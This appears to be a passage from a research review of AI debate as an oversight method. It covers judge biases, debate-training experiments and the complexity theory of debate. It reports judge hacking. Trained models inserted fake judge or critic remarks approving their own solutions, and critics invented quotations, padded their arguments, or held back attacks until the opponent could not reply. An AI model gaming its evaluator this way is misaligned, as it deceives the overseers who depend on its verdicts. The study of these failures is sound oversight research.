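The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with guesses and then built on that attempt. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

Repeating the instruction recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it arrived in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the score to 65.3, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. The model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation, which may be why it didn't recover fully.

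A judge that receives a debate one round at a time resembles the model that got the pieces one by one, while a fresh judge given the whole debate so far resembles the model that got them all together. The loss is probably smaller in judging, because the judge knows the question and both possible answers from the start, and researchers can tell it that more speeches are coming. Laban and Hayashi's models had to produce a complete solution from an incomplete request, without being told that more was coming. The strongest models in their study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind the current ones.

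### Is it better to speak first or last?

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first and may also benefit from a recency effect. The chance to reply could sway even a perfectly rational judge, because Bayes' rule makes order irrelevant only when the speeches stay the same, and a speaker who can reply may say something different. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous rounds because their earlier work had found that sequential debate can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

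Xu and colleagues found instead that the first speaker had an advantage. They looked at questions on which the stronger model and the two weaker ones would have given different answers on their own. When the group settled on one of those two answers, it was the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% of the time if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

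These results may not conflict. Xu and colleagues' groups had no separate judge, so the first speaker was influencing the other debaters. When the researchers told the stronger model to be less agreeable, it regained about 10 points of influence despite speaking last, which suggests that it had been deferring to the others. Debaters with assigned sides can't defer to each other, so the first speaker's advantage should largely disappear when a separate judge decides.

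Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the models wrote their opinions independently and the researchers changed only the order of presentation. The later opinions had more influence. This setup is closer to that of a judge who reads a finished transcript, and the result agrees with GPT-4's preference for the last team. The evidence therefore suggests that the last speaker has an advantage in a judged debate, although most of it comes from older models or from groups without a judge.

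### Do longer speeches win?

A judge's preference for longer text, known as verbosity bias, can look like an effect of extra arguments. *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) measured this bias by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The bias therefore depends heavily on the judge, though the study tested general answers to users rather than debate speeches.

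Writing more did not give models more influence in the discussions Xu and colleagues studied. Models told to be outgoing generally wrote longer justifications than models told to be reserved, but both kinds of instruction slightly reduced the influence of whichever side received them, by 3 to 4 points.

Verbosity bias becomes a problem when one side writes more than the other. An honest debater may need several sentences to explain why a short quotation is misleading, and a dishonest one can pad a weak case. If one side writes more by the same amount in every round, the total gap in length grows as the debate continues.

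### Controls for order, length and earlier answers

Even in a simultaneous round, one speech must come first on the page. Carro and colleagues therefore used both orders of the speeches, which turned 100 debates into 200. When researchers run sequential debates in both speaking orders, they should report the judge's accuracy for each order separately. If the judge is right 65% of the time when the honest debater speaks first and 81% when it speaks last, reporting only the 73% average would hide the last speaker's 16-point advantage.

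A word limit prevents very long speeches but doesn't make the two sides' speeches equally long. Under Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words, one debater could write 60 words and the other 100. Researchers can ask for a narrow range, such as 90 to 100 words, and check whether the side that writes more wins more often than it should.

To find out whether interim verdicts change the final one, researchers could give copies of the same model judge the same finished debates in three ways:

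- The whole transcript at once, with one verdict at the end.
- One round per message, with one verdict at the end.
- One round per message, with a verdict after each round.

A difference between the first two would come from receiving the debate in pieces, as in Laban and Hayashi's experiments. A difference between the last two would come from having already given a verdict. Fresh judges, each reading a shorter prefix of the debate, can provide the earlier verdicts without either problem.

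Researchers can randomly assign some human judges to give a verdict after every round and others to give only one at the end. The debaters must not see the interim verdicts, because these could change their speeches.

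## Do extra turns matter more when debaters are optimised to win?

Most of the debates in which extra rounds made no difference were between models not trained to win. Trained debaters repeat whatever has won before, including misleading speeches, so their opponents may have more to correct in the next speech.

Training also changes the purpose of the debate. In a post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training they would use only the proposer's first speech. The critique and any rebuttal are there to make the reward for that speech more accurate. The measure of success is how often the trained model's solutions are right, and the judge's accuracy matters only as a means to that.

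### How a rebuttal can matter without changing a verdict

Suppose a proposer has solved a problem correctly, and a critic earns a reward if the judge rejects the solution. The critic can bluff, for instance by attacking a line that isn't in the solution, or it can point out a small but real gap. In this invented example, the judge wrongly rejects the solution with the following probabilities.

| Critic's choice | No rebuttal | Rebuttal allowed |
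|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 60% | 10% |
| Small gap | 20% | 20% |

If the debate ends with the critique, training pushes the critic towards bluffing, and the judge rejects 60% of correct solutions. If the proposer can reply, it can show that the line the critic cites doesn't exist, so the critic does better by pointing out the small gap, and the judge rejects 20%. Once the critic has learned this, deleting the rebuttals from its debates leaves the rate at 20%, so an experimenter who removed them at that point would wrongly conclude that they were useless.

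Rebuttals also change the proposer's incentives. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of wrong solutions and, without rebuttals, 40% of correct ones. Getting the answer right then improves the proposer's chances by only 10 percentage points. If rebuttals raise the acceptance of correct solutions to 80%, that advantage grows to 50 points. But a proposer can also use its rebuttal to defend a wrong solution, and if that raised the acceptance of wrong solutions to 70%, the advantage would fall back to 10 points. Rebuttals therefore improve training only if they raise the acceptance rate of correct solutions more than that of wrong ones.

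### Early training without replies

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters, in which copies of Claude 2 gave one opening argument each about a QuALITY story, with no rebuttals. Each copy's reward included the judge's log-odds in favour of its answer. In a second version, the researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%.

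The debaters became more persuasive, but a given judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, so the gain in accuracy may have come mostly from training the judge. Arnesen and colleagues, whose own self-play training improved judge accuracy, say the 2023 work showed no significant increase. Because debaters never faced a reply to their arguments, the experiment couldn't test whether expecting one changes what they write.

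### Training with one, two or three speeches

Kenton and colleagues varied the number of speeches during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged. The judge can solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

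The researchers compared a solution alone (A), a solution with a critique (AB), and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal (ABA). A is the proposer and B is the critic, and the same model played both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they rewarded the model directly for correct answers to see how well it could do.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts separate correct from incorrect solutions:

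MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. One judge accepts 72 of the correct solutions and 20 of the 25 incorrect ones. Another accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 5 of the incorrect ones. Their accuracies are close, at 77% and 80%, but their MCCs are 0.26 and 0.54, because the first judge accepts nearly every solution. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking.

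In format A, the judge's approval kept rising while its MCC fell. The solutions' accuracy rose at first and then fell. The model had learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic and that declared the solution sound. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

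In format AB, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain at the peak is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't decline afterwards. On tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then.

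In preliminary runs with this judge, adding a rebuttal (ABA) gave no advantage over a solution and critique alone (AB). The researchers attribute this to the judge already being robust with only a critique. A rebuttal also leaves less training for the solution. Each training example improves one randomly chosen speech, so about half of the examples improve the solution in AB, but only a third do in ABA.

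### A weaker judge gains more from the rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. Each extra speech now helped, as the judge's MCC held up best in ABA, less well in AB and worst in A, and the accuracy of the solutions followed the same order. With a rebuttal, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy that AB had reached under the standard judge.

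This is the clearest evidence so far that a third speech can be useful. But it comes from the training curves for one type of problem, and the researchers did not test it statistically in the way they compared A with AB.

In one published debate from these runs, the proposer correctly finds two numbers x and y such that y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. The critic has no error to report, so it tells the judge to look very carefully at a derivative in the solution. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard and correct, and the judge accepts the solution. The judge explains that the critic doesn't challenge the calculation at all, so the judge might well have accepted the solution without the rebuttal.

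### Bluffs, capital letters and word limits

Against the weakened judge in AB, the trained critic mostly bluffed. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic did this despite instructions to confirm correct solutions, because its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one.

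The critic behaved much the same in ABA as in AB, so the prospect of a rebuttal doesn't seem to have deterred it from bluffing. The critic in the invented example switched to a better argument, but a real critic facing a correct solution may have no better argument to make. The benefit probably came from the rebuttals themselves, since the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading one. The proposer's rebuttals also used bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues say the result tentatively favours extra turns, but that the critiques and rebuttals weren't what they had hoped for.

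Even these results depended on word limits. In preliminary AB runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. According to the researchers' post, accuracy collapsed. They therefore penalized critiques and rebuttals longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They believe that debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

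A 150-word limit may not give a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. The critic also keeps its main advantage under the limit, because it can still adapt its speech to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues tried to train an honest critic by rewarding it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking the solution or supporting it. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the same model for classifying solutions directly, it learned to do so reasonably well. It could therefore learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its verdicts were too noisy.

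### Choosing the best of many speeches

Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, gave a credence for every exchange. The researchers then worked out which speech a debater would submit if it wrote several and chose the one that led to the best verdict for its side.

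This method is called best-of-n selection. If N solutions are in order from the judge's least favourite (rank 1) to its favourite (rank N), and the debater draws n of them at random with replacement, the probability of submitting the one at rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the submitted solution is in the judge's top ten 89% of the time. Increasing the number of draws, n, puts more pressure on the debater to please the judge, as further training would.

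The main experiment used only 28 questions, drawn from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, but no more than 60% of the time.

| Task | Selecting solutions with no critic | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Judge's approval rose, accuracy fell | Less judge hacking, higher accuracy | Accuracy rose further |
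| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Critique alone did not have to correct judge hacking | Accuracy rose |
| Lean proofs | Signs of judge hacking | Less judge hacking, higher accuracy | Approval rose, accuracy fell |

On the Lean proofs, the rebuttals evidently helped persuade the judge to accept bad proofs. This may be because the judge had no proof checker. If the critic says a cited theorem doesn't exist in Lean's library and the proposer insists that it does, the judge has to rely on memory.

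A debate also uses more computation than a solution alone, so the researchers let a proposer without a critic think for longer, by up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

The control does not rule out averaging as another explanation. Each solution's score was an average over many critiques, and over many rebuttals too in the longest format, so the judge evaluated the same solution many more times in longer debates. In a follow-up analysis, Arcadia Alignment found that this averaging had a large effect. Choosing the harshest critiques made little difference, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. In ordinary training, the judge would see far fewer exchanges about each solution, so the benefit of a rebuttal might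 be smaller.

The general pattern was similar for 30 randomly selected questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, and for other debaters and judges. Still, a method that needs 50,000 rebuttals for one question can't easily cover many questions or longer debates.

### A wrong counterexample that gave the right verdict

One LiveCodeBench problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. The proposer guessed an incorrect formula from a single example. A weak critique tested several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula worked for all of them, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The judge's confidence fell to zero when a stronger critique gave a counterexample.

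The critic was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. In the counterexample, the walk starts at a centre with two neighbours. The formula gives 6 steps and the critic gives 4, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other neighbour.

A critique can therefore improve the reward even if part of it is false. In the same example, an honest correction could also mislead the judge. If the proposer truthfully replied that 4 is wrong, the judge might regain confidence in a formula that doesn't work.

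### When the critic has the last word

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which judge hacking got worse during debate training. Both experiments trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, but differed in several ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
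| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly easy for the starting model |
| Speeches in a debate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Last speaker | Critic after 2, proposer after 3 | Always the critic |
| Length of a critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |

In the four-speech debates, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. This tactic needs two turns. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. With the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps.

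A fourth speech gave the critic a new way to exploit the judge, while the third speech in ABA gave the proposer a chance to answer. The amount of judge hacking depends on who speaks last and how much they may write, as well as on the number of turns. These two experiments can't separate the effects of these factors, because their judges and problems also differed.

Surprisingly, the proposer's solutions kept improving in the work by Wells and colleagues. A harsh judge can still give a useful reward if it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 10 of 50 correct solutions and 2 of 50 wrong ones. It is right only 58% of the time, but a correct solution is five times as likely to earn the reward. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point about imperfect judges. But the critic may eventually win every time. All solutions would then earn the same reward, and the proposer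 would have nothing to learn from.

### Why rebuttals can look useless in a test

These results don't contradict Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals made no difference at test time, since they explicitly left aside the value of rebuttals in training. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a solution and weren't trained to attack it, so most of their objections were worth hearing and a rebuttal had little to correct. Kenton and colleagues' trained critics rarely conceded, and Arcadia Alignment instructed its critics not to concede. If a critic attacks every solution, the judge learns little from the fact that it objects, but a rebuttal can help by showing which objections are unfounded.

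The judge's strength also matters. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only their weakened judge. Their standard judge gained nothing, which fits the test-time result. A judge can probably also be too weak to benefit. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. There may be a middle range in which a judge can't check a critique alone but can follow the reply to it.

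The training studies had conflicting results on whether the critic has to improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic worked about as well as one selected for winning. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions applies much weaker pressure than a full training run, in which the proposer has time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

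A rebuttal could help by correcting the judge's verdict or by changing what the critic and proposer learn to write, and nobody has yet separated these two effects. Researchers could do so by training one model with AB and another with ABA, then having the same judge read the ABA model's debates with and without the final speech. If the verdicts were equally accurate but the ABA model still wrote better solutions than the AB model, the rebuttal would have helped by changing what the model learned during training.

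## How many turns should a truthful verdict need in theory?

Extra rounds didn't make judges significantly more accurate in the experiments, but in theory they should help with hard enough questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei show that each added turn lets a fast judge settle harder kinds of questions if both debaters argue perfectly.

### A move for every reply

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win from a pile of four by taking one counter and then, after the opponent's turn, taking whatever is left. The first player therefore has a move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins.

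Two debaters can settle the question by playing the game. The one who claims that the first player can win moves first, and the other replies. After three turns, the judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see who took the last counter, which doesn't require knowing the winning strategy. The same demonstration takes five turns from a pile of seven.

A single game is good evidence only if both sides play perfectly. With a pile of three counters, the first player should lose, but wins if both players take one at a time.

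To turn this into a general result, Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the debaters unlimited computing power and replace the human judge with a fast program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The table shows which yes-or-no questions such a judge can settle.

| Turns | The answer is yes if | Class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
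| 0 | The judge's program says yes | P | A fast program can answer them unaided |
| 1 | There is a proof that the judge accepts | NP | A fast program can check a proof of "yes" |
| 2 | There is a claim that the judge accepts after every possible reply | Σ₂P | A "yes" means that some claim survives every reply |
| A fixed number, n | There is a claim such that for every reply there is a further claim, and so on for n turns | ΣₙP | A "yes" means that the first side can win an exchange of n turns |
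| A number that grows as a power of the question's length | The same pattern continues for that many turns | PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes |

Two turns can be enough for a truthful verdict. If one debater names a holiday destination as the best and the other may name a better one, a judge who can compare two places can find the best of any number, because the first debater wins only by naming the best place.

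A debate needs more turns when the judge can't see a flaw without help. In the paper's example, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might favour Bali after two turns, Alaska after three and Bali again after four. The debate should therefore continue until a debater has no effective reply left, even if the judge felt sure much earlier.

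### Halving the disagreement

A debate can be much shorter than the full argument because it only has to follow the point in dispute. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine, including five up to 10. The honest debater knows there are only four up to 10 and challenges that half. The dishonest debater then claims there are two primes from 6 to 10. If it names them as 7 and 9, the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3.

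Each challenge halves the range, so 20 numbers need at most five challenges and a billion need about 30. With a claim and a challenge at each step, a dispute about a billion numbers takes only about 60 turns.

Debates need many more turns if the debaters can only reveal facts. In Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model, N rounds are enough for a question that depends on N facts, but with one round fewer the verdict can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the honest debater must show that ten switches are all on and can reveal one per round. After nine rounds, a judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off is only 50% sure that all ten are on. If the honest debater could instead claim that all ten are on and challenge the opponent to name one that is off, two turns would be enough.

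A dishonest debater in this model can also use up rounds by raising a false problem that takes one or more rounds to explain away. The number of turns needed for a truthful verdict therefore depends on such distractions as well as the question.

### Guessing a digit from a few pixels

The same 2018 paper includes an experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Two programs see a digit that the judge can't. One argues for the correct label and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a neural network trained on random sets of pixels. The debating programs choose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game.

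| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change its lie | Honest wins if the liar must commit to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Choosing the pixels through debate explains only part of the best-known result, the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%. With random pixels, the judge chooses among all ten digits. When the liar commits to a label, the judge compares only two digits, and the honest program can pick pixels that rule out that lie. The middle column is a fairer comparison because the judge still considers all ten digits. In that column, debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six.

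The results for the committed liar are still impressive, because an image counted as an honest win only if the honest program beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game.

Comparing four pixels with six doesn't isolate the effect of two extra turns either, because the judge sees more of the image and the researchers trained a separate judge for each number of pixels. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points even when the pixels were random.

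The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The honest program could reveal only non-black pixels, so it couldn't show that a stroke of the 8 was missing, however many turns it had.

### A long debate with little to read

The judge may not have to read all of a long debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that a judge must read to reach the correct verdict.

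Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 payments. One writes out the running total after every payment, and the other names a line where it goes wrong. The judge checks only the addition on that line.

The general method works the same way. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to an error. If the computation uses 1,024 gates, which are logical operations on one or two bits, the judge reads ten bits to find the disputed gate. Three more bits give the gate's output and its two inputs, so the judge reads 13 bits. For s gates, the limit is log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of gates adds only one bit.

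In another method, the debaters start at the computation's final output and take turns choosing which input to trace back. This debate has about as many turns as the computation has layers of gates, and the judge reads at most one bit more than the number of layers. The first method needs only one very long speech and one short reply, so debaters can sometimes replace many turns with a longer speech.

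If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits. The paper also proves that the questions a judge can settle by reading some fixed multiple of log₂(n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the question's length.

For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge must read about 20 bits, but that is close to the minimum. If checking the debate takes n³ gates, the judge must read about 63 bits. That is still tiny, but a person may need a long time to understand even one disputed step. The method also assumes that the opponent can always find the error.

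### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems in 2020, they often couldn't find the error in a dishonest opponent's argument. The dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, without either knowing which step had failed. They call this an obfuscated argument.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which one to challenge. Halving the range further doesn't help, because the honest debater would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

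Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest ones were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments each had around 30 steps when less than half complete, and the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

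A calculation shows why checking more steps helps so little. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. If the judge checks a random step and finds it true, its confidence that the whole argument is true rises from 50% to only 50.25%. After the judge has checked 50 different steps and found them all true, its confidence is only 67%.

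Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can reliably settle only questions in a class called MA, however many turns they have. For these questions, someone can write out a complete proof that a fast program using random numbers can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument simple enough for a human to judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's reasoning was short.

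### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover chooses one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. If the prover correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error, it gains more points the larger the error is.

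Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next step, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

The estimator could give a sound argument the same doubtful estimates, so the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needs 100 separate claims to all be true has a ρ of 100, which makes it very fragile.

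The protocol also assumes that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim it raises and that each step contains only a few such claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, so the prover's strategy must be fixed first and the estimator must adapt to it. If no stable argument is available, a dishonest prover still can't win on average, but an honest one may lose too. The main theorem in an earlier version relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

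Extra steps also weaken the incentive to be honest. After d levels of smaller claims, the protocol guarantees the honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this minimum is about one four-millionth of a point, and each additional level divides it by four. A reward that small would be hard to detect in noisy training.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of its smaller claims to debate further.

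For example, a debater might claim that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption, when a majority would be enough to justify it. If no majority really supports it, at least a quarter of the papers on the debater's list don't belong there, so an opponent who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. But if the debater relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single wrongly listed paper would overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can win by pointing out that the conclusion depends on every one of those papers.

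The chance of following a false claim all the way to the judge falls with each level. If the chance of following it is one in four at each of five levels, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. Around 3,000 repetitions would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Checking every branch instead, with 99 claims at each level, would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims. Each debate is short, so most of the effort comes from repetition.

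Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only collects human judgments and uses no information about how people make them. A substantially better protocol would have to use information about how human judgments relate to one another.

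### When nobody can answer the last speech

Kovařík and Carey point out that debaters can make much bolder claims when they know their opponent won't get to reply. In the debate about Maren, the dishonest debater could save another misleading quotation for the final speech, and the judge would never hear its context. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues similarly saved their attack for the last speech. Adding one more turn only gives the other side the last word.

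In the digit experiment, moving last helped the honest program much more when the liar could change its lie. With four pixels and a liar free to do so, the honest program won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved last, a difference of about 17 percentage points. When the liar had to commit to one label, the honest program won 83.8% of the time moving first and 86.7% moving last, a difference of about 3 points.

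Debaters could also speak simultaneously in the final round, but then neither could refute the other's closing claims. A different approach is to keep the ending uncertain. Suppose an unanswered lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and a refuted one lowers it by 30. If the debate continues after each speech with probability δ, and the opponent refutes every lie it can, a lie changes the chance of winning by

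20(1 − δ) − 30δ = 20 − 50δ points.

A debater gains from lying only if δ is below 0.4. In a speech that the debater knows is the last, δ is 0 and the lie gains the full 20 points. With δ = 0.8, a debate lasts five speeches on average, and a lie loses the debater an average of 20 points. Even then, there is a 20% chance that the debate ends before anyone can reply to the lie.

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters couldn't be sure which speech would be the last, though they might have been able to guess from the judge's credences. Open-ended debates can also last too long. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so they made debaters give up part of their score to pursue a claim further.

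### A simulation with an uncertain ending

Handfield, García and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, simulated debates that could end at random after any argument. Two debaters start with random beliefs about three true-or-false statements. Each argument rules out some combinations of beliefs, and a debater whose combination is ruled out has to change their mind. Debaters gain points for the true beliefs they hold at the end and lose points each time they change their mind.

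When arguments never ruled out the truth, debaters who cared strongly about the truth argued boldly in short debates, even though this could force them to change their minds. In longer debates, one debater often did better by arguing more cautiously and letting the other do the difficult work, so the pair's final beliefs were slightly less accurate. Debaters who cared little about the truth refused to debate, so on average half their beliefs were correct.

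Longer debates became risky when the debaters sometimes accepted invalid arguments, because once such an argument had ruled out the truth, later arguments could lead the debaters even further from it. Bold arguing worked best in short debates, but in long ones, strategies that sometimes ended in stalemate produced more accurate beliefs.

This simulation doesn't show whether an uncertain ending discourages lying, because every debate had one. It also has no judge to persuade, and the debaters want true beliefs for themselves. The results about errors are more relevant to judged debates, since a longer debate could also mislead a judge who accepts a bad argument and never reconsiders it.

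### Where real judges differ

In the halving debates, the verdict depends entirely on the judge's final check. If a judge gets 10% of these checks wrong, more turns won't fix the mistakes, and a dishonest debater can steer towards claims that the judge is likely to misjudge. *AI safety via debate* warns that people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also keep trusting a debater's most moving point after the opponent has refuted a different one, although a single refuted claim is supposed to lose the debate.

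A fast program can also check a step without understanding its subject, but people find this difficult. The paper describes a hypothetical debate of 100 statements in which a human judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, that judge can still settle any question in PSPACE, but the researchers expect people to make more mistakes this way. When Barnes and colleagues tried free-form debates, even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably reach the correct answer.

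Language is also less precise than the statements in the proofs. In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater could say "between 5 and 10" and decide later whether that includes 5. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from before the dispute, which can't tailor its answers to the dispute. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions with proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge has little extra to read.

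Model judges can also be swayed by which debater had the last word, as Kenton notes in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

The original theorem assumes that debaters already argue well, but they also have to learn to do so. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should make learning central. Even if the honest debater could always win in a given number of turns, it might never learn the winning strategy in training.

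## How can one test whether a judge is converging on the truth, and when to stop?

Proofs about debate assume a judge who gets the final check right. With a real judge, researchers have to work out from its recorded credences whether more rounds bring it closer to the correct answer or only make it settle. A judge is stable once its credence stops moving, possibly on the wrong answer. It converges on the truth if its credence in the correct answer approaches 1 as the debate gets longer. Researchers can see stability in a single debate, but to detect convergence on the truth they need many debates and must know the correct answers.

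### Two plots of the same judge

Suppose a judge gives answer A a credence of .70 but expects the next speech to raise it to .80. The judge already has a reason to raise its credence to .80, so it should do so now. An ideal judge may expect its credence to change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

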